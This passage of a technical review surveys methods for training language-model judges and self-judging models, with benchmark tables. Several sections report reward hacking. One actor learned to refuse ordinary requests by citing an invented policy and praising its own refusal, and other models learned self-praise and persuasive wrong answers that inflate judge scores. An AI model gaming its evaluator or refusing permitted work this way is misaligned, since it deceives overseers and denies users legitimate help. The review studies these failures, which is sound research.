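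The gain over Llama 3.3 was largest in math, where accuracy rose from 55.4% to 69.6%, and in reasoning, where it rose from 43.9% to 56.1%. Accuracy on coding fell slightly. Math and reasoning questions often require a judge to find the right answer itself, and training on math pairs gives practice in that. Training on altered instructions mainly teaches a judge to spot off-topic responses, which rarely helps when both of GPT-4o's responses address the question.

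The results on RM-Bench and FollowBenchEval are more consistent. With both models, EvalPlanner scored 12 to 15 points higher than its seed on each test. On RM-Bench's hard subset, where style can mislead the judge most, the Llama 3.3 version rose from 64.8% to 84.3%. A plan that lists the constraints in advance should be particularly useful on FollowBenchEval, but again, without results from a version that doesn't plan, it is unclear how much the plans contributed.

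### J1 and rewards for the whole judgment

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and trains them on EvalPlanner's data. The two methods are therefore easy to compare, since they differ mainly in how they use known verdicts for training. J1 uses GRPO. For each prompt, the judge writes five judgments, and each earns 1 if its verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. If three of the five are correct, each correct judgment gets an advantage of 0.82 and each wrong one gets −1.22.

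The advantage covers the whole judgment, and the five judgments can take different approaches from the first word. Training can therefore make criteria that lead to correct verdicts more likely, which EvalPlanner's pairs could not do. J1 does not require a plan. Its prompt tells the judge to think before deciding and suggests stating criteria and, when useful, writing a reference answer. Whitehouse and colleagues also tried a prompt in EvalPlanner's style, with a separate plan and execution. On six tests with the 8-billion-parameter judge, each prompt did better on three, by at most 2.3 points, so a required plan seems to add little under this kind of training.

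The results below include scores on PPE, a large benchmark from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). One part compares the judge's choices with people's preferences on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and the other tests whether the judge picks the correct answer from two options. Whitehouse and colleagues trained the smaller EvalPlanner judge themselves.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval | PPE, correctness | PPE, human preference |
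|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (seed) | 69.5 | 54.0 | 32.3 | 30.2 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| EvalPlanner 8B | 83.0 | 68.1 | 30.2 | 45.3 | 53.0 | 55.5 |
| J1 8B | 85.7 | 73.4 | 42.0 | 48.3 | 59.2 | 60.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (seed) | 85.4 | 69.5 | 48.6 | 52.2 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| EvalPlanner 70B | 93.8 | 82.1 | 56.6 | 65.4 | 70.2 | 65.6 |
| J1 70B | 93.3 | 82.7 | 60.0 | 69.3 | 72.9 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 68.9 | 71.7 | 76.5 | 68.0 |

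J1 scored higher than EvalPlanner on every test except RewardBench at 70 billion parameters. The advantage is clearest in the small models, where EvalPlanner gained 13.5 points on RewardBench but ended slightly below its seed on JudgeBench and both parts of PPE, while J1 improved on all of them. At 70 billion parameters, most differences are small. The RM-Bench comparison is uncertain because the two papers give identical figures for the seed and for EvalPlanner, but one describes them as position-consistent accuracy and the other as accuracy in a single order. J1's RewardBench results are probably slightly inflated, because Whitehouse and colleagues chose their checkpoints by RewardBench score.

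Neither method changed the larger judge's agreement with human preferences by more than 0.4 points, which is within the sampling error for about 10,000 comparisons. J1 training did raise accuracy on questions with correct answers by 7.2 points. Individual preferences are too noisy for any judge to come near 100% agreement, but DeepSeek-R1 reached 68.0% without training on these pairs. Labels from altered instructions and reference answers seem to have taught a capable judge to spot errors better without teaching it much about what people like.

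DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, also beat J1 on every benchmark except RewardBench. A model with strong general reasoning can evidently judge as well as one trained to judge, though DeepSeek-R1 is nearly ten times the size of J1.

### Consistency between orders

J1's training set contains each pair in both orders, and the two versions go into the same batch. This allows a second kind of reward, which is 1 only if the judge is correct in both orders. Whitehouse and colleagues tested this reward on the 8-billion-parameter judge. On the correctness part of PPE, the share of verdicts that changed with the order fell from 36.8% to 28.7%, and position-consistent accuracy rose from 39.1% to 43.9%. Accuracy in a single order fell from 59.2% to 58.4%. The J1 results in the table above come from judges trained with the simpler reward.

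In GRPO, a consistency reward adds something only if it differs among the correct judgments of the same prompt. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, also gave correct judgments a bonus when most of the judge's verdicts were correct in both orders. They found that the bonus had no effect on training, because it applied equally to all correct judgments of a prompt. Rewards of 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 became 2, 2, 2, 0 and 0, which give the same advantages after GRPO's normalization.

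The other way to avoid position bias is to show the judge one response at a time. J1's pointwise version scores each response from 0 to 10, with one decimal place allowed, and its training needs no reference scores. The judge scores the two responses in a pair separately, and both judgments receive a reward of 1 if the chosen response has the higher score. Scores of 7.5 for the chosen response and 6.0 for the rejected one therefore receive the same reward as 3.0 and 2.0, while scores of 8.0 for both receive 0.

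This avoids the leniency that meta-rewarding produced. The judge earns no extra reward by raising all its scores, and if the scores bunch up at the maximum, they tie and it loses the reward. But a judge that assesses one response soundly can still go unrewarded because it misjudged the other.

On the correctness part of PPE, the small pointwise judge ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 43.9% position-consistent accuracy for the best small pairwise judge. For the larger judges, the figures were 65.0% and 61.2%. The small pointwise judge gave equal scores to 9.4% of pairs. Averaging 32 scores per response raised the larger pointwise judge to 74.8%, mostly by breaking ties, as the 11 judgments per response did in meta-rewarding. Unlike the self-taught evaluator, the pointwise judge would fit directly into a self-rewarding loop.

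### Whether higher judge scores lead to better responses

Neither project used its judge to train an actor. Saha and colleagues left that to future work, and Whitehouse and colleagues inferred from J1's results on PPE that it would be useful as a source of rewards. Evidence linking judge scores to response quality therefore has to come from other studies.

A judge's benchmark score is strongly linked to its usefulness when the judge only selects among finished responses. Malik and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model write 16 responses to each prompt and let each of 113 reward models choose one. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose. *RM-Bench* found a similar relation on code and math.

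That link is much weaker when the reward model is used for training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same actor with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method from which GRPO derives. The actor averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training and about 60 afterward, with little difference among reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2. A poor reward model led to worse results, but beyond a moderate level, more accuracy brought no further gain. Results dropped when the reward model and the actor were mismatched, even if both derived from the same version of Llama. A model that judges its own responses avoids this mismatch, which is an argument for training the judge and the actor together. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* had already found in 2024 that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results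 after training.

These were mostly reward models that output a number without written reasoning. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that reason. The reference judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores, then used GRPO to train actors on the smaller judges' scores. In the agreement figures below, 100 means identical scores and about 0 means chance agreement.

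| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's scores for the actor by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, trained only by GRPO | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the reference judge's reasoning, then GRPO | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the reference judge's reasoning, then GRPO | 89.3 | High |

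Agreement did not predict how the reference judge would score the actor. The actor trained by the judge with the highest agreement scored poorly, while the one trained by the judge with the lowest scored well. All five actors learned to earn nearly full marks from the judges that trained them. Where the reference judge disagreed with those marks, the actor had found errors specific to the small judge. Larger judges without reasoning helped for a while, delaying this and allowing a higher peak before the decline.

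The judge trained only by GRPO is the most similar to J1, although its labels came from another model rather than from constructed pairs. The actor trained against it exploited it much as the other actors exploited judges that didn't reason. This suggests that an actor could also exploit J1 if J1 supplied its rewards, but the result doesn't test J1 directly.

The two high results were worse than they looked. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from a Llama 3.1 8B actor trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it refused ordinary requests. When asked for an essay on habits for success, it claimed that a platform policy forbade writing text, marked the end of its response, and then added a favorable assessment of its own refusal and an invented policy to justify it. All the responses they read followed this strategy. The reference judge gave them high scores, even after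 Liu and colleagues rewrote its prompt to guard against the strategy.

The trick also worked on the creative writing part of a newer version of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the same actor scored 89.6%, above Google's Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Arena-Hard was also one of the two main benchmarks for meta-rewarding. Nothing suggests that meta-rewarding's much shorter training produced a similar trick, but a high score from a language model is weak evidence of quality unless someone also reads the responses.

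### When accuracy helps and when it does not

Raychev and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about reasoning. They trained Qwen3 judges of five sizes to compare short stories, then used them to train actors. The reference was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on pairs of Reddit stories ordered by votes, which agreed with the vote order on 79% of new pairs. At every size, judges that reasoned before deciding matched the reference more often than judges that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight comparisons, the verdict-only judges produced actors with a higher peak rating.

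Training the judge was still worthwhile. With a trained 4-billion-parameter judge that gave only verdicts, the actor's rating under the reference judge peaked at 961, compared with 476 with an untrained one. As with chess ratings, only the differences count. With a trained reasoning judge, the actor peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 it reached at the same point with an untrained reasoning judge. In another experiment, partly trained reasoning judges were better sources of reward than the fully trained one, even though that one was more accurate.

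The two studies may be less contradictory than they seem. In both, the small judges that did well worked the same way as the reference judge, so they may have missed the same things it did. Liu and colleagues' reference judge reasoned, and the successful small judges had copied its reasoning. Raychev and colleagues' reference judge and successful small judges gave only verdicts. The judges that learned to reason by GRPO alone did worse in both studies. But Raychev and colleagues used fine-tuning to train the verdict judges and GRPO to train the reasoning judges, so reasoning itself may not be why the reasoning judges did worse.

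Tasks with checkable answers remove the need for a reference judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on GSM8K with rewards from judges that saw no reference solution, then checked the answers against the real ones. AUC is the probability that a judge rates a random correct solution above a random wrong one. The results for a 1.5-billion-parameter actor after 150 steps were:

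| Source of reward | AUC at the start | Solutions the judge accepted | Solutions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.68 | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.81 | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87 | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Reference answers | – | – | 61% → 65% |

Every judge accepted more solutions as training went on, but none had made the actor more accurate by the end, though better judges reduced its accuracy less. Even the strongest judge accepted a fluent solution whose last step added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. The study is small, with two to four runs per combination and judges with no special training, but it measures correctness directly. The results suggest that as judges become more accurate, they first limit the actor's decline and only later begin to improve it.

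Properties of a judge other than accuracy also affect training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used medical and science questions to compare judges that marked each criterion of a rubric true or false with judges that rated it from 0 to 10. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the ratings matched the labels of three stronger models less often than the true-or-false marks did in all four settings. Yet training with ratings produced better actors in seven of eight comparisons, though most of the differences in the actors' scores were only one or two hundredths on a scale from 0 to 1. This was probably because ratings produced fewer ties, which gave GRPO more differences to learn from. The result fits the finding in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a judge must separate an actor's outputs as well as rank them.

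Zhang and colleagues also varied whether the judge wrote its critique before or after its verdict. Putting the verdict first produced the best actor in 12 of 16 settings. They suggest that a weak judge can write an inaccurate critique that then leads it to the wrong verdict. EvalPlanner and J1 both rest on the assumption that reasoning should come first, and their results support this for accuracy on fixed pairs. It is still unclear from the 2026 evidence whether reasoning first is also better for training an actor.

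### Judge benchmarks in late 2026

RewardBench no longer separates good judges from one another. EvalPlanner scored 93.9 on it in January 2025, already near the top of the range that Norman and colleagues found in 2026. RewardBench 2 left more room for improvement when it appeared in June 2025. Its top reward model averaged 84.1 and scored 66.3 on following precise instructions. Newer models have since overtaken the ones behind these scores and the JudgeBench and RM-Bench scores above, so the scores are more useful for measuring what training added to a particular seed model than for estimating how well today's best models judge.

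The harder problem is that all of these benchmarks use fixed responses, whereas an actor in training keeps changing its responses to score higher with the judge. The 2026 studies therefore test a judge by training an actor with it and evaluating the trained actor by other means. This takes far more compute than running a benchmark, and the result depends on a second judge unless the task has checkable answers.

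Judges also remain weak on some questions that only experts can label. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

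## Training one model to answer and judge in the same reinforcement learning run (2025)

EvalPlanner and J1 trained only judges. Meta-rewarding trained one model to answer and judge, but in separate rounds of judging and DPO. In 2025, several groups combined both kinds of training in a single reinforcement learning run, where any update can change both how the model answers and how it judges.

Four systems from 2025 differ mainly in how they reward the judge. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded it for ranking responses in the same order as existing preference data. *SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded it for recognizing correct answers to problems with a reference solution. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Moonshot AI used similar problems to update the judge of a very large model. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded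 the judge only for writing its score in a form that a program can read.

| System | Seed model | What rewards the judge | What rewards open-ended responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| URPO (July) | Mainly Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement with known rankings | The model's own scores |
| Kimi K2 (July) | Kimi K2, about 1 trillion parameters | Signals from checkable tasks, in an unspecified form | The model's own rankings |
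| SPARK (September) | Qwen2.5-7B, and two Qwen2.5-VL models that also read images | Agreement with an answer check | Nothing, as training has no open-ended prompts |
| Multi-Agent Evolve (October) | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | A readable score | The model's own scores |

### One training batch in URPO

A URPO batch contains 256 prompts of three kinds, in equal parts in the main experiment. The model writes eight outputs for each prompt, and GRPO compares each output's reward with those of the other seven. The source of the reward depends on the kind of prompt:

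1. For a math or coding problem with a checkable answer, the outputs are solutions, and a program checks each one.
2. For a preference item, the prompt contains a question and two or more responses whose ranking is already known. The outputs are judgments that score every response, and each judgment earns more the better its scores match the ranking.
3. For an open-ended instruction, the outputs are responses. The model then sees all eight in one judging prompt and writes a score for each. Those scores become the rewards.

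The reward for a judgment in the second case is Kendall's τ (tau), a measure of agreement between two rankings:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Suppose the known ranking of four responses is A, B, C, D, and a judgment scores them 9, 7, 8 and 4. Five of the six pairs are in the right order and one, B and C, is not, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If B and C had received the same score, that pair would have counted as zero and τ would have been 5/6, or 0.83. As in J1's pointwise version, raising all the scores does not increase the reward. The reward also discourages ties, because guessing the order of a pair raises τ on average whenever the guess is more likely right than wrong.

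The judgments in the third case are not rewarded. GRPO treats their scores as fixed numbers and adjusts only the probabilities of the responses. If the model were rewarded for giving higher scores, it would soon learn to give everything full marks. In URPO, the model instead learns to judge from the preference items, whose labels it cannot influence.

Lu and colleagues left open-ended instructions out of the first 100 training steps so that the model could practice judging before its scores counted. After that, the model judged each group of eight responses once, whereas meta-rewarding averaged 11 judgments for each response. They don't mention shuffling the eight responses to offset position bias.

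### URPO with and without preference data

Lu and colleagues removed one kind of data at a time to see what each contributed. They also trained a separate judge on the same preference data, froze it, and used it to reward an actor. Their AlpacaEval 2 results use GPT-4o as the judge, so the win rates are not comparable with earlier ones.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | RewardBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Average on six math tests |
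|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.22 | 41.61 | 24.73 |
| Without preference data | 62.39 | not reported | not reported |
| Without checkable problems | 84.70 | 43.11 | 28.58 |
| Without open-ended instructions | 85.15 | 31.43 | 35.03 |
| All three kinds | not reported | 44.84 | 35.66 |
| Separate frozen judge | 83.55 (the judge) | 42.24 (the actor) | 32.66 (the actor) |

The paper's abstract presents scores of 44.84 on AlpacaEval 2 and 85.15 on RewardBench as results of one method, but they come from different models. The model with the 85.15 judging score was never trained on open-ended instructions, and its responses scored 10 points lower than the seed model's. Of the training mixes that include prompts where the model scores its own responses, only the one without checkable problems has a full set of results. The model trained on that mix improved by 27 points at judging and by 1.5 points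 in AlpacaEval 2 win rate, and the second gain is smaller than the sampling error.

Preference data accounts for most of the improvement in judging. Without it, the RewardBench score rose only from 57.22 to 62.39. Lu and colleagues gave no AlpacaEval 2 score for this ablation, which removes judge training, so it doesn't show how much an untrained judge would have hurt the responses. They also never froze the model's own judge partway through a run.

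On AlpacaEval 2, URPO scored 2.6 points higher than a model trained with a separate frozen judge, the closest alternative. In three other comparisons, which started from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and a version of Llama 3.1 8B, it led by 3.0, 2.5 and 5.3 points. Chance is unlikely to explain a lead in all four comparisons, but Lu and colleagues don't say whether the win rates control for response length. URPO's lead in math was less consistent. It was 3 points in the first comparison and between −0.2 and 1.0 points in the other three.

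URPO's actor trained directly on the preference data, while that data influenced the other actor only through its judge's scores. This difference could explain URPO's lead, so the result does not show that a judge should keep changing. Training an actor to judge while taking its rewards from a frozen judge would separate the effect of the data from the effect of a changing judge.

### SPARK and exercises made from checked answers

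URPO depends on large preference datasets, whereas SPARK gets its labels from solutions that ordinary reinforcement learning discards. When a model trains on problems with reference answers, it writes several solutions to each, and a program marks them right or wrong. Liu, Zang and colleagues reuse the marked solutions to train the model to judge.

Suppose the reference answer to a problem is 12, and the model's four answers are 12, 12, 15 and 9. The program gives them rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and GRPO trains the actor on these. The same answers then supply three kinds of exercise:

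- **Single answers.** The model sees the answer 15 and must say whether it is correct.
- **Pairs.** The model sees 9 and 12 and must pick the correct one.
- **Corrections.** The model sees 15, must recognize that it is wrong, and must then solve the problem properly.

A program can mark all three without preference data or a second model. The exercises also change as the actor does, because they consist of its current mistakes. Some exercises show the full reasoning rather than just the final answer, but the label still depends only on the final answer.

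Liu, Zang and colleagues compared SPARK with ordinary GRPO on answers alone, on judging alone, and on both. They tested judging with RewardBench 2 and, for images, VL-RewardBench.

| Training | Image model 7B: math | RewardBench 2 | VL-RewardBench | Text model 7B: math | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 45.8 | 47.7 | 51.2 | 49.5 |
| Answers only | 55.2 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 51.8 | 48.4 |
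| Judging only | 53.7 | 48.1 | 53.9 | 51.6 | 43.6 |
| Answers and judging | 56.5 | 48.9 | 54.4 | 53.2 | 48.3 |
| SPARK | 58.8 | 49.3 | 62.7 | 56.6 | 58.8 |

Adding judge training to answer-only training raised the math average by 1.3 points in the image model and 1.4 in the text model. SPARK's full lead over answer-only training is larger, at 3.6 and 4.8 points, but SPARK also includes corrections, which give the model practice in answering. No experiment left out only the corrections, so their share of the lead is unknown. The text model's math average is also fragile, because about 70% of its gain over the seed model comes from solving eight more problems on two small competition sets.

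Part of the image model's lead may come from second attempts at test time, since SPARK lets a model judge its own answer and try again if it finds a mistake. This lowered the untrained image model's average from 49.1 to 39.9, because it misjudged many of its answers, but raised the answers-only model's average from 55.2 to 56.6. The same comparison lists only one figure for SPARK, 58.8, which is also its main result. If that figure includes second attempts, the fair lead over answers-only training is 2.2 points instead of 3.6.

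Training the text model only on judging made it a worse judge, lowering its RewardBench 2 score from 49.5 to 43.6, which Liu, Zang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Adding training on answers brought the score back only to 48.3. SPARK reached 58.8, apparently because it drew its exercises from the model's current answers, included corrections, or both. The 32-billion-parameter image model also improved, from 57.0 to 60.3 on RewardBench 2 and from 57.2 to 65.0 in math, but there is no version trained only on answers to compare it with.

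Liu, Zang and colleagues describe a loop in which a more accurate judge gives the actor better training signals. Their own procedure has no such loop, because a program computes the reward for every answer without using the judge's verdicts. If judging practice improves the answers, it must do so through the shared weights.

*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a related method, also found that practice in answering does little for judging. It trained one model to alternate between reasoning steps and critiques of those steps. The model caught 31.6% of wrong steps when only its answers and their format were rewarded, and 57.3% when its critiques were rewarded too. GPT-5-mini labeled the steps, and its labels agreed with checkable answers about 90% of the time on a subset. Using the critiques as an additional reward for the reasoning brought no reliable improvement.

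### Kimi K2 and a judge updated from checkable tasks

Kimi K2 applied self-judging at a much larger scale and to open-ended requests such as creative writing. Moonshot first gave the model some judging ability by fine-tuning it on public and internal preference data. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote several responses to a prompt as the actor, then compared them in pairs and ranked them as the critic, Moonshot's term for the judge. The ranking supplied the reward.

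The comparisons use three sets of rubrics. The core rubrics cover clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone. The prescriptive rubrics prohibit a response from opening with a compliment to the user or the question, and from explaining why it is a good response. Moonshot's staff wrote the third set for particular kinds of instruction. Some rubrics can be mandatory, and the critic may weigh the rest against its own preferences.

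Throughout the run, Moonshot updates the critic using the actor's latest attempts at tasks with checkable answers. According to the company's Kimi website, this keeps improving the critic's accuracy "on the latest policy", meaning the current actor. The idea resembles SPARK's, but here the critic also rewards open-ended responses. Moonshot expects what the critic learns from checkable tasks to improve those judgments too.

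The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* gives too little detail to test this expectation. It doesn't specify how checked answers are used to update the critic, or whether the actor and critic share one set of weights during the run. It reports no judging accuracy, no comparison of responses before and after reinforcement learning, and no ablation with a frozen critic.

Kimi K2 did well on open-ended tasks. It scored 85.0% on the creative writing part of the newer Arena-Hard, compared with 59.3% for DeepSeek-V3, and in July 2025 it ranked fifth on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 user votes. The votes are better evidence than the writing score, because the actor that Liu, Yu and colleagues trained in 2026 scored even higher on the same writing test by cheating. But the votes reflect all of Kimi K2's training, so they don't show how much the critic contributed.

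### Multi-Agent Evolve and a judge rewarded for its format

Multi-Agent Evolve adds a third role, a proposer that writes the questions. The proposer's reward has three equal parts: the judge's rating of the question, how low the judge scores the solver on it, and whether the output has the right format. Half of the solver's reward is the judge's score and half is for format. The judge has no reference answers, but it follows a strict rubric that limits an answer with any factual or logical error to 3 out of 10.

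The judge's own reward is 1 if its output contains exactly one properly marked score, 0.5 if it contains several, and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on whether the score is right. For example, one question in Chen and colleagues' paper asks how many colors a map of five regions needs. The sample answer uses four, although three are enough, so it deserves a low score. A judgment that gives it a 9 would earn the same reward as one that gives it a 2.

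This leaves few ways for the judgments to improve. Producing a readable score helps, because training replaces an unreadable one with a neutral value. Better problem solving could also improve judging through the shared weights, though the URPO run without preference data suggests that this effect is small. The format reward provides no training signal once every judgment has the right format, because equal rewards give each judgment zero advantage.

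Chen and colleagues did not measure judging accuracy, but they print one question that the judge rated highly. It asks which of four salt solutions is best for a sore throat. Under its rubric, the judge should have given the question a lower rating because at least two of the options fit the description about equally well.

The solver still improved, with its average over 22 benchmarks rising from 55.33 to 59.87, as graded by programs or other models rather than by the judge. Without judge training, the average was 57.24, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that the judge needs training. Another of their ablations casts doubt on this. Removing the format reward should leave the judge with no reward at all, yet the average fell only to 59.44. Unless they removed that reward only from the other two roles, both ablations stop the judge's training, so the 2.2-point difference between them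 has another cause. That cause may be random variation, since two benchmarks account for nearly half of the drop without judge training.

The untrained part of the judge seems to matter more. It keeps low-rated questions out of the pool the solver learns from, and without this filter the average fell to 56.15.

SERL, which Ou and colleagues tested against meta-rewarding, rewards the judge for being consistent with itself. This reward at least depends on the judge's verdict, but a consistent judge can still be wrong.

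### When the standard moves

With a fixed judge, a rising average reward means that responses are improving by that judge's standard, even if the standard is flawed. If the judge changes during the run, the average can also rise because the standard has shifted toward what the actor already writes.

Suppose a correct but cautious response scores 7.0 and a wrong but confident one scores 6.6. GRPO makes the correct response more likely relative to the wrong one. If later updates lead the judge to score confident responses 0.6 points higher, the wrong response scores 7.2 and GRPO favors it instead. The average score rises from 6.8 to 7.1, so the model appears to be improving even though the responses are the same. A judge that becomes equally lenient toward all responses does little harm until scores tie at the top of the scale, as they did in meta-rewarding.

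Responses can also adapt to the judge's existing weaknesses even if its standard doesn't change. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) used DPO to train Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts. The gap between the judge's scores and the true accuracy widened by 0.14, while accuracy stayed flat. With the same data and algorithm but rewards from reference answers, the gap barely moved and accuracy rose by 0.03. Self-judged training also made wrong answers more convincing to other models. The share of wrong answers accepted by all the judges, drawn from three model families, rose from 44% to 65%.

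The four systems guard against these problems to different degrees. SPARK avoids them in training because the judge's mistakes can't raise its actor's reward. URPO mixes known rankings into every batch, which corrects the judge if it drifts from them. But it drops GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, which would have slowed any drift. A third of URPO's prompts have checkable answers, but these protect only the responses to those prompts.

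Kimi K2 has the most safeguards: fresh checkable tasks for the critic, limits on response length, hand-picked examples that keep the model from forgetting, and the two prohibitions. The ban on self-justification addresses a known trick. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trained a model to simulate the environments in which AI agents act, warns that a model can learn to add self-praise to its output to raise a judge's score. To counter this, it based part of the reward on a rule-based check. Unlike a prohibition, such a check also works against tricks that nobody anticipated, but only where an answer can be checked.

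Multi-Agent Evolve has the weakest protection against drift in its judge. Its question filter and rewards depend on the same judge, and no outside labels correct it. Chen and colleagues report stable training for more than 250 steps, but the judge could still have drifted during that time. None of the four papers tracks the judge's accuracy during a run, which would detect drift directly.

### For and against shared weights

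Sharing weights is cheaper, since Liu, Zang and colleagues estimate that a separate reward model roughly doubles the GPU cost. It also avoids the mismatch between actor and reward model that Malik and colleagues found. Even a small model can judge its own responses adequately. *Grad2Reward* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on four sets of open-ended and scientific questions, and found that using the model as its own judge worked nearly as well as using outside judges with up to 30 billion parameters. That method extracts a more detailed signal from each verdict than GRPO does, so the result may not apply to the four systems here.

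Sharing parameters may also make a judge harder to exploit, according to a theoretical argument in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026). The paper considers an actor, a judge and an editor that share most of their parameters, with a small separate part for each. If training in judging and editing constrains every direction in which the shared parameters can move, the actor can learn to exploit the judge only through its own small part, whereas a separate actor could use all of its parameters.

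However, the proof's definition of exploitation covers only small changes that leave the judge and the editor as they were. It excludes changes that make the judge more lenient toward the actor's habits, although this is the particular danger of sharing weights. As far as their descriptions show, the systems in this section also have no separate parts for each role, and only the prompt determines which role the model plays.

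The main objection to using one model as both actor and judge is that a model that makes an error because of a false belief will probably approve the same error when judging. This risk depends heavily on the model. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Qwen3-4B accepted 65% of its own wrong answers before any training, while Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 13% and showed less inflation after training.

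Training for one role can also interfere with the other. *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (2024), an early attempt to combine the roles, fine-tuned a model on responses and comparisons together. Adding data from a model that had already learned from human preferences made the responses much better and the judging slightly worse. Similarly, training SPARK's text model on answers alone lowered its score on RewardBench 2, a test of judging, by 1.1 points.

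### From checkable answers to open-ended requests

Checkable answers are the easiest source of reliable labels for training a judge, but self-judging is most useful for requests without checkable answers. Kimi K2's design relies on judging skill carrying over from the first kind of request to the second, and SPARK is the best test of whether it does. All of SPARK's judging exercises were math problems, yet its image model gained 3.5 points on RewardBench 2 overall and only 0.4 on the math questions, so almost all of the improvement was outside math. The text model gained 9.3 points overall and 14.7 in math. If the benchmark's six categories count equally, math accounts for about 2.5 of those 9.3 points.

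Lu and colleagues also claim a transfer, on weaker evidence. Their judge trained on preferences and checkable problems scored 85.15 on RewardBench, compared with 83.55 for a separate judge trained on preferences alone. But a judge trained on the mix without checkable problems had already scored 84.70, and the remaining 0.45 points are within sampling error. On RewardBench's Reasoning category, where solving problems should help most, the model trained on checkable problems scored 2 points lower than the separate judge. The two papers test different things, since URPO's model only solved the checkable problems, while SPARK's also judged solutions to them.

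SPARK's result on RewardBench 2 is limited because most questions in that benchmark have one response that is better for a definite reason, such as a factual error in the others or an instruction they failed to follow. Recognizing such faults is more like checking a math solution than deciding which of two good letters reads better. J1 also trained on pairs with a definite better answer, and its larger judge's agreement with human preferences hardly improved. SPARK did not test agreement with human preferences, and it never used its judge to reward an open-ended response. Kimi K2 did use its critic that way, but Moonshot did not publish a measurement of what the checkable tasks added.

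Training on checkable tasks also leaves some biases uncorrected. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* acknowledges that its rubrics may favor confident answers even when a question is ambiguous, because they penalize hedging and reward a single clear recommendation. Math problems with one right answer don't teach the critic when to prefer a hedged answer, so more training on them would not correct this bias.

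## Expert-trained checks on the judge in DeepSeekMath-V2 (November 2025)

Training that rewards only correct verdicts does not check the reasoning behind them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to check that reasoning too by having experts grade the judgments. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that judges mathematical proofs, a second model that checks the judge's analyses, and a proof writer that learns from both.

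Proofs suit this kind of training because many have no final answer to check. DeepSeek's model writes its proofs in ordinary prose, so programs such as Lean, which check proofs written in a formal language, can't check them.

### Learning to score proofs

DeepSeek calls its judge a verifier. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, and describes any flaws it finds. It then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or missing details, or 0 if it has a fatal error or a serious gap.

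Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs for them. Mathematical experts scored a random sample on the same three levels. GRPO then trained the verifier to match them, with the reward

R = R_format · R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

Here s′ is the verifier's score and s is the expert's. R_format is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise. If the expert gave a proof 0.5, the verifier gets a reward of 1 for the same score and 0.5 for a score of 0 or 1. If the expert gave it 0, the verifier gets no reward for a score of 1.

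### Right score, invented flaws

The verifier can earn this reward even when its analysis is wrong. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and the expert scores it 0. The verifier misses the division, wrongly objects to a valid inequality elsewhere, and also scores the proof 0. Because the scores match, the verifier earns the full reward, and GRPO makes the whole analysis more likely, including the invented flaw.

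Other judges have the same problem, because a judge choosing between only a few possible verdicts can easily be right by luck. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared judges' critiques with human ones on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written comments. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique with 26% of its correct verdicts. Correct answers to math problems rarely came from invalid reasoning, probably because a correct number is much harder to guess.

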